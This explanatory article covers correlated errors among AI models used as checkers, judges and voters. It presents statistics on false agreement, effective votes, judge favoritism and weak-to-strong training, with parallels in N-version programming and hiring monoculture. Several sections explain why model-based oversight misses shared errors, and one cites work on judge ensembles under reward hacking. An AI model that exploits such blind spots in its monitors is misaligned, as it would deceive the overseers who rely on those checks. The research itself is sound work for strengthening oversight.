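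The odds that one model's answer is right are 4 to 1. They rise to 16,000 to 1 if the answer matches that of an independent model whose mistakes are spread across many wrong answers, but to less than 12 to 1 if it matches the correlated model's. Even on yes-or-no questions, agreement from an independent model would raise the odds to 16 to 1.

The correlated model is still useful when it disagrees. It gives a different answer on 140 of the first model's 200 errors, so someone who investigated all 240 disagreements would find 70 percent of those errors and miss the 60 on which both models give the same wrong answer.

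### Accuracy and correlation

A second model often just has to accept or reject a claim, so it can be wrong about a false claim only by accepting it. Gorbett and colleagues study how often two models both accept a false claim, and express this false-agreement rate in terms of the models' error rates and error correlation.

Their formula rearranges the earlier one for error correlation. The joint failure rate is now the share of false claims that both models accept, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares that each model accepts, and *r* is the correlation:

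false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the independence baseline, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. The error rates also set limits on the total:

max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1) ≤ false agreement ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂)

The upper limit holds because two models can't both accept more false claims than the stricter one accepts. The lower limit is above zero only when their error rates add up to more than 100 percent. If each model accepts 70 percent of false claims, for example, they must accept at least 40 percent in common. Gorbett and colleagues tested models' direct answers on matched true and false claims, and just over half of the model pairs had error rates that added up to more than 100 percent, because the models tended to say yes.

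If two models have error rates of 10 and 5 percent, their rate of false agreement is 0.5 percent when the errors are independent and could be as high as 5 percent if the errors overlap fully. Their accuracy alone therefore leaves a tenfold uncertainty about how many false claims both will accept.

A less accurate checker can be the better choice if its errors are less correlated with the model's. Suppose a model accepts 10 percent of false claims. A checker with the same error rate and an error correlation of 0.5 leaves 5.5 percent of false claims undetected. A checker that accepts 20 percent of false claims leaves only 4.4 percent undetected if the correlation is 0.2, but 6.8 percent if it is 0.4.

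The probability that an agreed claim is false depends on how many of the claims are false to begin with, as well as on the false-agreement rate. If two models jointly accept 80 percent of true claims and 9 percent of false ones, and half of all claims are true, a claim they both accept is true 90 percent of the time. If only one claim in ten is true, the figure drops to about 50 percent, so agreement is less reliable when there are more false claims to catch.

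Gorbett and colleagues measured this probability using pairs of claims in which exactly one was true. For the typical pair of models, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that both accepted were false on three datasets, which covered reading comprehension, inference and film reviews. On a fourth dataset of simple factual statements, the figure was under 3 percent. (The researchers first adjusted the models' answers to reduce their bias toward yes.)

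### Pairing different families

People who want an independent check often choose a model from another developer. In the probe tests by Gorbett and colleagues, using one lowered the error correlation but hardly changed false agreement.

Part of the reason was the choice of models. Two of the five families had only one model each, so those models, which were less accurate than average, appeared only in cross-family pairs. The table leaves them out and splits false agreement into the formula's two terms. "Mass-mean" and "logistic" are two ways of fitting a probe.

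| Probe and pairing | Error correlation | Expected by chance | Due to correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean, same family | 0.36 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean, different families | 0.30 | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic, same family | 0.42 | 3.8% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Logistic, different families | 0.38 | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.4% |

Choosing a model from a different family only modestly reduces the part due to correlation, which is about half of the total, and doesn't affect the rest. When only models of similar size were compared, the reduction was no longer distinguishable from chance, though this comparison included far fewer pairs.

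Accuracy had a larger effect. Using probes instead of the models' answers lowered false agreement from 13.3 to 9.1 percent, and nearly all of the improvement came from the chance term, which fell from 9.3 to 5.4 percent. Even so, two probes disagreed on only about 40 percent of the more accurate probe's errors.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Adding more models is another common remedy. Condorcet's jury theorem supports it when voters are independent and each is right more often than not, because the majority then becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Correlated voters provide less information, and a formula from survey statistics estimates how much less.

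Suppose *k* judges have equal error rates and every pair has the same error correlation, *r*. The share of judges who are wrong varies from question to question. If *v* is the variance of one judge's errors, the sum of *k* judges' errors has a variance made up of *k* individual variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances (the extra variance from two judges erring together), each equal to *rv*. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the share:

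variance with *k* correlated judges = (*v* ÷ *k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *n* independent judges, the variance would be *v* ÷ *n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the effective number of votes:

effective number of votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The two models in the opening example have an error correlation of 0.375, so together they count as 2 ÷ 1.375 = 1.45 independent votes. As a panel grows, its effective number of votes approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the error correlation. At a correlation of 0.391, five judges count as 1.95 votes, nine count as 2.18, and no panel can exceed about 2.6.

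### A panel of nine judges

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

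The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8 percent. Kohli estimates that a panel with the same individual error patterns but independent votes would have been right on about 94 percent.

That comparison somewhat understates the panel's usefulness, because identifying the best judge requires knowing the correct answers. The average judge was right on 67.5 percent of the pairs, so using the panel instead of a randomly chosen judge gains 4.5 points on average. On two similar datasets, however, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

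Unanimity was also less reliable than it looked. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1 percent, while independent voting would have produced an error rate of about 0.02 percent. Those 29 were among 51 pairs that all nine judges got wrong. If the judges had picked at random between the two wrong labels, all nine would have matched on only about one in 256 of those pairs.

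An "error" in this test means a departure from the human majority, and the people often disagreed. At least 80 of the 100 people chose the same label on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs. If 45 people choose one label and 40 choose another, a judge that chooses the second label counts as wrong, although that label may be reasonable. Several judges that choose it will appear to make the same mistake.

Contested labels don't seem to be the main explanation, though, because the effective number of votes was still only 2.67 on the 179 clearer pairs. Kohli also tested the nine judges on RewardBench, where they choose the better of two responses and the correct answers are fixed. The effective number of votes was 1.99, and the panel was right 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 95.5 percent for the best judge.

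Nine votes is also too high a standard, because some questions confuse almost everyone. Kohli estimates, based on samples of ten labels per pair, that panels of people labeling the original 1,000 pairs would be worth 5.8 votes. The models' two votes fall well short of that, but the gap is smaller than a comparison with nine suggests.

Changing the prompt or weighting the more accurate judges more heavily made little difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their average error correlation to 0.456. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies.

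The effective number of votes depends only on the average correlation between pairs of judges, so it doesn't determine how often the whole panel is wrong at once. Suppose nine judges had the same average error rate as those in Kohli's test, but all copied a single verdict on a random 39 percent of items and judged the rest independently. They would also be worth 2.18 votes, but all nine would be wrong on about 13 percent of items, compared with 5 percent in the test. Anyone who plans to rely on unanimous verdicts should therefore measure how often those verdicts are wrong.

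### Judges that resemble the models they grade

When a judge model grades another model's answers, shared errors can distort the grades as well as hide mistakes. Suppose a judge is right on 80 percent of questions and gives credit whenever an answer matches its own. Another model that is also 80 percent accurate scores 76 percent if it shares errors with the judge as in the opening example, but only 64 percent if its errors are independent and scattered. This 12-point gap can arise even if the judge doesn't recognize a related model or prefer its writing style.

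Kim and colleagues found a similar distortion when they used leading models as judges, treating their answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. They credited weaker models for mistakes they shared and gave stronger models no credit for correct answers the judges had missed. Such a judge is therefore least suited to measuring improvement beyond its own accuracy.

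Goel and colleagues tested judges in a more realistic setting. Nine open models read other models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions and decided, without an answer key, whether each was correct. The researchers separately measured how similar each judge was to each model by applying CAPA to multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because more accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble capable judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations for individual judges still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

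In one case, Qwen2.5-72B, acting as a judge, accepted 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model in its family, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B got 51 percent correct, compared with 41 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Some leaderboards try to prevent favoritism by leaving the judge out of the ranking, but that doesn't remove an advantage for models that resemble the judge.

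### Learning from a weaker model

Goel and colleagues also studied weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker one's labels. Researchers use it as a stand-in for a future in which people must supervise models more capable than themselves. Surprisingly, the stronger model often ends up more accurate than the model that labeled its training data.

The experiments paired four supervisor models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three student models of 7 to 9 billion on 15 language tasks. On average, the students started at 75.1 percent accuracy, the supervisors reached 79.2 percent after training for the task, and the students reached 82.5 percent after learning from the supervisors' labels.

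Student models gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models. A plausible reason is that a false label does the most damage when the student would have made the same error, because nothing it has learned conflicts with the label. A supervisor with different weaknesses can also teach the student something new.

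To test whether the supervisor passes knowledge to its students, Goel and colleagues trained another copy of each student on the correct answers. On the test questions that this copy got wrong and the supervisor got right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was correct 42 percent of the time. They attribute this to knowledge gained from the supervisor, but some of it may be chance, since two training runs rarely produce identical mistakes on hard questions.

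These are correlations, so neither the judging results nor the training results establish that similarity is the cause.

### Programs that fail together

Software engineers relied on agreement between programs long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses whatever output the majority produces. Some advocates also thought it would make testing cheaper, because testers could run two versions on a huge number of inputs and assume the programs were right wherever they agreed, without working out the correct outputs.

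Researchers had assumed that separately written programs fail independently until Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that uses simulated radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more.

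The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the inputs. On 1,255 inputs, however, two or more programs failed. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed on two of the inputs.

Students who had never met made some of the same mistakes. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everyone, and they don't blame the specification for these faults.

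### Why independent authors fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out what varying difficulty does to independence. Let the difficulty of an input be the share of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on it. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on an input is its difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, this is:

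chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

Programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. If the conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26 percent of the time instead of the 25 percent expected under independence. The difference is small because the chance of tails varies little between conditions. When most inputs are easy but many programmers mishandle the same few, the variance in difficulty can be far larger than the square of the average difficulty.

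For language models, "difficulty" in this sense includes any misconception that many of them share. Difficulty can also depend on how a program is developed. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the theory to programs developed by different methods and finds that using different methods makes simultaneous failure less likely.

In this theory, extra votes also do harm when more than half of all programs fail on an input, because a larger panel is then more likely to get it wrong. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, a system is most reliable with seven versions and gets worse with more. The same effect appears in the car wash question, which 42 of the 53 models answered wrongly. A model picked at random is wrong 79 percent of the time, but the majority of three randomly chosen models would be wrong 89 percent of the time, and the majority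 of nine would be wrong 99 percent of the time.

### Voting among AI-written programs

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the original experiment four decades later with AI agents as the programmers. It used the same specification, the same number of acceptance tests and another million random inputs. The 48 programs that passed were written in three programming languages by five agent systems running a range of models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini.

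Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected by chance. Most of the faulty programs made mistakes in two closely related conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the agent or the programming language often made no difference, and some programs from different systems failed on exactly the same inputs.

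Ron and colleagues still found a benefit from voting. Across every possible group of three programs, a majority vote lowered the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged 173 failures. Voting is good at removing such isolated faults, but it can't remove a fault that two of the three programs share. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

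Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study on a wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems and counted a program as reliable only if it passed every test for its problem. After they discarded programs that failed a few basic checks, the remaining programs were reliable 88 percent of the time on their own, 90 percent in groups of three and 91 percent in groups of five.

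Voting achieved only 43 or 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Voting among programs from the same model achieved 27 percent with three programs and 24 percent with five. Nogueira and colleagues' baseline treats all tests for a problem as equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee's theory suggests this is unrealistic, so part of the shortfall probably comes from some tests being harder than others. Whatever its cause, the shortfall is the same for someone deciding whether to trust a vote.

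## Can shared errors be found without correct answers to compare against?

The measures of shared error described so far all need correct answers, but people often ask one model to check another because they don't have correct answers. Models' verdicts can prove that some errors exist, but an error that every model makes consistently looks the same as a correct answer.

### Why agreement alone is not enough

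Suppose two models both accept the claim that drug A works better than drug B. They are both right if the claim is true and share an error if it is false, but their verdicts are the same either way. Gorbett and colleagues make the general point that reversing which claim is true turns agreement on the truth into a shared error without changing any verdict. Collecting more verdicts doesn't help, because the same reversal is possible for every claim.

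Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a similar result for judges that give scores. If four judges all give an answer 8 out of 10, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 6 and all four judges may overrate long answers by two points. Afrin and Shihab divide each judge's error into a shared part, *c*, and an individual part, *u*. With *J* judges, and no correlation between the parts:

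error variance of the average score = Var(*c*) + Var(*u*) ÷ *J*

expected disagreement = Var(*u*) × (*J* − 1) ÷ *J*

Averaging judges' scores doesn't reduce the error they share, and that error can't be measured from how much they disagree. If four judges have only individual errors, each with variance 1, their expected disagreement is 0.75 and the error variance of their average score is 0.25. If they have only a shared error with variance 1, they never disagree, but the error variance of their average is 1, four times as high.

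The problem gets worse when a developer uses the scores to pick the best of many answers, because the highest score may go to an answer that benefits from the shared error. Afrin and Shihab give an upper limit on how much the winning score overstates quality. The limit grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers, so it more than doubles when the number goes from 2 to 32.

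In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three language models diagnosed students' difficulties in 100 items from math tutoring dialogues. The models' agreement with each other, measured by kappa, was 0.76 to 0.78, conventionally considered substantial, but their agreement with the human consensus was only 0.52 to 0.60. Anyone who saw only the models' answers would have had no sign of this gap. Some of the diagnoses are open to interpretation, though, so a model that differs from the human consensus isn't necessarily wrong.

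Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If two judges give different answers to 40 of 100 yes-or-no questions, one of them must be wrong each time, so at least one judge has made 20 or more errors. A company that requires 85 percent accuracy from both judges then knows that at least one falls short. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this kind of logic to build alarms that never go off by mistake but can miss problems. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) points out that complete agreement between two experts doesn't rule out any level of accuracy.

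### Estimating error rates from agreement

One way to estimate error rates without correct answers is to assume that errors are independent. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) does this for patient records, where observers may make mistakes and nobody knows the patient's true response. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each observer's error rates by comparing their answers with that guess. It then uses those rates to revise the guess, giving more weight to observers who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

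In a simple case, three models answer yes-or-no questions, each with accuracy *a* whether the right answer is yes or no. If their errors are independent, any two of them agree at the chance rate already used for error consistency:

agreement rate = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

Someone who knows only that the models agree on 68 percent of the questions can work backward to an accuracy of 80 percent. (An accuracy of 20 percent also fits, so the method has to assume that the models do better than chance.)

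Suppose that every pair of models shares errors as in the earlier example, with both right on 700 of 1,000 questions and both wrong on 100. They agree on 80 percent of the questions. Because the formula treats agreement on wrong answers as evidence of accuracy, it gives an estimated error rate of 11 percent instead of the true 20, and an estimated joint error rate of 1.3 percent instead of 10.

Gorbett and colleagues tested the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates error rates without correct answers, on real models. Two models' false agreement can't exceed the lower of their true error rates, so the lower estimated rate should be a ceiling on it. On film reviews, false agreement exceeded this ceiling for 51 of 78 pairs of models, compared with only 9 of 105 pairs on simple factual statements. The method can therefore work, but a user without correct answers can't tell when it has.

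Adding judges doesn't necessarily make their combined answer more reliable. If nine judges are each 80 percent accurate and all answer yes, the odds that they are right are about 262,000 to 1 if they are independent, but only 4 to 1 if they always copy one another (assuming yes and no are equally likely beforehand). *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three judges in which a method that assumes independence assigns a probability of nearly 1 to the wrong answer, even when given each judge's exact error rate. The paper also proves that, for some kinds of dependence, such a method's error rate stays substantial however many judges it uses, even if every judge is better than chance.

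Other methods replace the independence assumption with a different one. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each judge's score as a mixture of true quality and hidden biases, such as a preference for long answers. It reduced errors by up to 26.8 percent across 12 benchmarks. One version assumes that quality causes the strongest variation shared by the judges, so it may treat a shared bias as quality if that bias affects scores more than quality does. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings as a safeguard.

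Afrin and Shihab tried CARE with five judges choosing among 32 attempts at each of 120 math problems. The chosen attempt was correct for 9.2 percent of problems, compared with 10.0 percent using an average of the judges' scores. This is weak evidence against CARE, because the model that wrote the attempts rarely got a problem right, and the difference was well within the margin of error.

### The consistency floor

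Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that some shared errors exist without assuming anything about how models err. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and ask each model about both claims separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, even if we don't know which. If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. The fraction of claim pairs on which this happens is called the consistency floor, because the rate of false agreement can't be lower.

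In the paper's example, two models judge 100 pairs, each with one true and one false claim, and both accept the false claim in 10 pairs. In 6 of those, both also accept the true claim, so the floor on the false agreement rate is 6 percent. The floor doesn't count the other 4. In the simplest such case, which the researchers call a shared flip, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Someone who doesn't know which claim is true can't distinguish this from both models being right.

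Suppose the two models also accept only the true claim in 80 other pairs. An observer without the answers sees 6 pairs in which both models accept both claims and 84 in which they accept the same single claim. The models could be right on all 84 or wrong on all of them, so the rate of false agreement could be anywhere from 6 to 90 percent. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the verdicts alone can't narrow this range.

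They measured the floor for 15 open models, using the models' text answers and probes of their internal activations. They followed each claim with a question about whether it was true, answered once with "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the last layer's activations at the answer word. A mass-mean probe averages the activations for true claims and for false claims, then scores a new claim by which average it is closer to along the line between them. A logistic probe learns the weights that best separate true claims from false ones.

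The table shows the percentage of false agreements that the floor certified and, in parentheses, the percentage that were shared flips. In the remaining cases, one model accepted both claims and the other accepted only the false one.

| What the researchers read | Simple facts | Reading comprehension | Inference | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 98 (0) | 74 (5) | 71 (4) | 85 (1) |
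| Text answers, adjusted for yes-bias | 78 (1) | 33 (29) | 30 (27) | 45 (17) |
| Mass-mean probes trained on one claim per pair | 81 (1) | 20 (50) | 46 (24) | 32 (31) |
| Mass-mean probes trained on both claims | 77 (1) | 5 (73) | 21 (47) | 34 (26) |
| Logistic probes trained on one claim per pair | 98 (0) | 62 (12) | 60 (16) | 59 (17) |
| Logistic probes trained on both claims | 48 (18) | 37 (25) | 39 (23) | 37 (30) |

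The first row overstates the floor's power because the models tended to answer yes. A model that answers yes to everything contradicts itself on every pair, which makes its errors easy to certify. For the second row, the researchers matched the rate of yes in the text answers to that of the mass-mean probes. The floor then certified less than half of the false agreements on every dataset except the simple facts.

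Training on both claims usually made the floor less useful, because the probes learned to accept one claim and reject the other. When such a probe accepts the false claim, it usually rejects the true one, so the error remains but no longer produces a contradiction. A perfectly consistent model would have a floor of zero no matter how often it was wrong, so the floor is least informative about highly consistent models, which are the ones people would most like to use as checkers.

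The guarantee also requires that exactly one claim in each pair be true. Only the simple facts came with real negations, such as the claims that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. For film reviews, the two claims were that the review was positive and that it was negative, but a mixed review could arguably be both. Anyone using the method on new material would have to write the opposite claims and check that they really were opposites.

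### Finding the errors inside the models

The floor shows that false agreements exist but doesn't identify most of them. Gorbett and colleagues therefore trained a detector on both models' activations. It ranks the claims that both probes accept by how likely they are to be false. Its score is how often it ranks a random false agreement above a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

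When the researchers trained and tested the detector on different claims from the same dataset, it scored 0.82 with mass-mean probes. On datasets it had not seen, it scored only 0.64 to 0.66, depending on the type of probe. On the simple facts, checking the top-ranked tenth of the accepted claims found 78 percent of the false agreements when the detector was trained on the same dataset and 38 percent when it was not. The mass-mean detector did worse than chance for 67 of 428 combinations of a model pair and an unseen dataset. People who need such a detector usually lack correct answers for their own data, so they should expect results closer to the lower scores.

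Combining the two models' activations did not improve detection. A detector that used only the better of the two models' activations scored about 0.01 higher than the joint detector. Logistic probes trained to tell true claims from false ones did better still, scoring 0.90 on the false agreements of the mass-mean probes. The models' activations contain signs of their errors, but none that can be found only by comparing two models.

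A stronger reader is therefore the best way to find the errors that weaker readers share. But anyone who has a stronger reader would probably use it from the start, and would still need to find the errors that stronger readers share. Those errors seem harder to detect. The detector scored only 0.73 on the logistic probes' false agreements, although this may be partly because there were fewer of them.

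The researchers also tried ranking claims by the confidence of the less confident probe, which requires no correct answers beyond those used to train the probes. This ranking scored 0.71 with mass-mean probes and 0.77 with logistic probes, higher than the detectors scored on unseen datasets. When time for human review is limited, it makes sense to check the disagreements first, then the agreements where either probe was unsure.

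### When a model agrees with itself

Another common sign of confidence is how often a model repeats the same answer. Ding tested this using 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models for a class assignment. The students asked each question 50 times, using graduate-level science problems with four options and competition math problems with whole-number answers. More consistent answers were more likely to be correct, but the correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59.

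The most consistent model, the full-size GPT-4.1, was not the most accurate. In 77 percent of the tests on science questions, it gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time, and that answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. On the same questions, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was that consistent in only 62 percent of tests, and its answer was wrong in 36 percent of those. Across all tests, the smaller model's majority answer was correct 52 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the larger model.

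Some of the consistency came from the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options on 48 of the science questions and repeated the test. The content of GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer stayed the same across all orders for only 35 percent of those questions.

Ding also checked whether models from another company would catch GPT-4.1's errors, using 46 of the science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of them and chose the same wrong option on 10, about twice as many as expected after accounting for the models' tendencies to pick certain answer letters. The figures were similar for Claude Haiku 4.5, but for Claude Opus 4.7 the excess wasn't statistically significant. These samples are very small, and GPT-4.1 dates from 2025. Ding also notes that some of the questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key.

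Checking whether repeated answers agree can still save computing time. In a simulation, stopping once the answers agreed reduced the number of samples by 60 percent without increasing the error rate. This works even when agreement is poor evidence that an answer is correct, because further samples would mostly have repeated the same answer.

### What some correct answers add

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, study how to estimate the share of items with some property, such as the share of online comments that are toxic. If the models' errors can depend on each other in any way, a panel's answers are consistent with any share from 0 to 100 percent. The answers become informative once a sample with known labels shows how accurate the panel is:

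(*w* + *b* − 1) ÷ *b* ≤ true share ≤ *w* ÷ *a*

Here *w* is the share of items the panel labels toxic, *a* is the lowest plausible share of toxic items that it labels correctly, and *b* is the same for harmless items. If the panel labels 40 percent of comments toxic, and the sample shows that it labels at least 80 percent of toxic comments and 90 percent of harmless ones correctly, the true share of toxic comments must be between 33 and 50 percent. This range holds however correlated the models' errors are, as long as the panel is at least as accurate on the new comments as those minimums. It doesn't show which comments the panel got wrong.

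Afrin and Shihab show that using a stronger model's answers in place of known labels can create the appearance of shared error, because any mistake by the stronger model makes all the judges look wrong in the same direction. They instead use two references whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge. They multiply the judges' apparent errors against one reference by those against the other, so that the references' own mistakes cancel out on average.

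The method worked in simulations, but on real math problems 80 pairs of answers were far too few to give a useful limit on the judges' shared error. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a precise enough measurement would take about 100,000 pairs.

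## What makes decisions and checks more independent?

Shared errors are hard to find after the fact, so it makes sense to try to prevent them. Decisions about people and checks on models need different remedies. Two employers who rank applicants the same way can add some randomness to their decisions so that they don't always reject the same people, but randomness would only make a fact-checker less accurate.

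### Lotteries for close calls

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) propose lotteries for things like jobs and medical treatment. They follow Broome's view that someone with a slightly weaker claim should get a slightly smaller chance rather than none. In the simplest version, the organization draws one name at a time, and each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim.

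A lottery like this will sometimes favor a very weak claim over a very strong one. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected to Broome's theory with a case in which one patient would die without a medicine and another would lose only a finger. It would be very unfair if the second patient won the medicine in the lottery. Jain and colleagues answer this with a partial lottery, which randomizes only the close calls.

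Suppose four employers use the same ranking of 1,000 applicants, and each can interview 250. Without a lottery, they all interview the same 250 people. With a partial lottery, each employer interviews the top 125 and separately draws another 125 names at random from the next 250. Each person in the draw has a one-in-two chance of an interview with each employer, so about one in 16 gets no interview. The number of applicants without an interview falls from 750 to about 641, but those 641 include about eight people whom all four employers would have interviewed without the lottery.

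The employers need to hold separate draws, because if the vendor holds one draw and sends the result to all four, they will again interview the same people.

How much a lottery reduces accuracy depends on how well the scores distinguish people near the cutoff. Jain and colleagues tested this with Swiss records from 2003, where the goal was to help people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. When they chose the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, they were right 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for a random choice. Using a partial lottery for half of the places lowered accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. In a separate simulation with more than two decision-makers, randomization that lowered accuracy by about 2 points reduced the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20 percent.

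Another option is to randomize only where models disagree. Jain and colleagues trained 11 versions of a model on different samples of the data. They accepted everyone whom all 11 versions placed in the top quarter, and held a weighted lottery for those whom only some versions placed there. With random forests, this method allocated 32 percent of the places by lottery and lost 0.2 points. Allocating as many places by a lottery near the cutoff lost 0.6 points.

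Neither method helps someone the shared model badly underrates very much. An applicant wrongly ranked 900th in the example would still get no interviews. Retraining helps only if some versions of the model rank that person much higher, which is unlikely if all the data has the same flaw.

Hedden and Raghavan object to the moral argument because Broome doesn't argue for lotteries between people with unequal claims, and they think fairness may require giving the job to the person with the strongest claim. Their point about fixed numbers of jobs also applies, since a lottery can spread interviews among more people without creating more jobs. Jain and colleagues themselves rule out lotteries in criminal justice, because a court should judge each defendant without comparing them to others.

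### Pooled scores

The ensemble that did best in Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations makes the shared score more accurate. But every employer still relies on that one score, so an applicant whose score is too low can't get a different one from another employer.

Suppose three lenders approve anyone who scores at least 60. A good borrower deserves a 63, but a flaw in the credit records lowers the expected score to 57. Each lender's score has independent random error, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The borrower has a 27 percent chance of approval from each lender and a 62 percent chance of approval from at least one. If the lenders average their scores and all use the result, the borrower's chance falls to 15 percent, because averaging reduces the random error but leaves the flaw in the records.

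Separate scores also help people who deserve a 57, so the lenders may prefer the average. Hedden and Raghavan mention another kind of ensemble, which gives each candidate the highest score from any of the algorithms. It keeps the benefit of a lucky second opinion, but a fault in the combined system would still affect every client. Employers could also use a pooled score to identify the close calls and then each hold a separate draw.

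### Limits on vendors

Hedden and Raghavan quote a proposal to ban any one company, or its algorithm, from dominating a whole sector of hiring or lending. Such a law would prevent the most complete kind of monoculture, but market share doesn't reliably predict how often the same people are rejected everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues note that one company's models can differ a lot in whom they reject, and that models from different companies can reject the same people.

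Using different models from one developer can also reduce exclusion, as it did in the simulation by Kim and colleagues. Requiring a dominant vendor to give its clients models that make different errors might therefore help applicants more than splitting the vendor into several companies with similar models.

Another reason to limit concentration is that an outage at a large vendor could delay hiring at thousands of employers, as Bommasani and colleagues point out. Employers that pool their data through one vendor may also compete less for workers, even though the law forbids them from agreeing on wages.

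### Audits by position and by person

New York City requires a yearly independent bias audit of some automated hiring tools. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's sample calculation appears to combine data from different positions and employers, which could hide racial disparities like those they found at pymetrics. They recommend testing each position separately.

Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms. A statistical correction for this reduced the number of pymetrics positions showing adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82. Less than a quarter of the affected positions accounted for 80 percent of the affected applications, so auditors could start with those.

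Better audits will achieve little without enforcement. In *Algorithmic Monoculture*, the blogger elmerdata describes a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, which found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had identified one compliance problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17.

Bias audits compare groups, so even a well-enforced one won't reveal whether the same individuals are rejected everywhere. An audit of individuals would follow each applicant across employers and compare the rate of systemic rejection with the independence baseline. US agencies can't do this with the data they collect. Companies with at least 100 employees report their workforce demographics each year, but only as totals. Discrimination law also covers only certain traits, such as race, age and gender, and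 the people rejected everywhere may have none of these in common.

Vendors have the necessary records, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain them. They also want legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the European Union does for online platforms with at least 45 million EU users. The vendor pymetrics shared its data voluntarily, but the researchers worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same. Even with access, checking whether a person rejected by one vendor's clients was also rejected by a rival's clients would require linking records across vendors, which raises greater privacy concerns.

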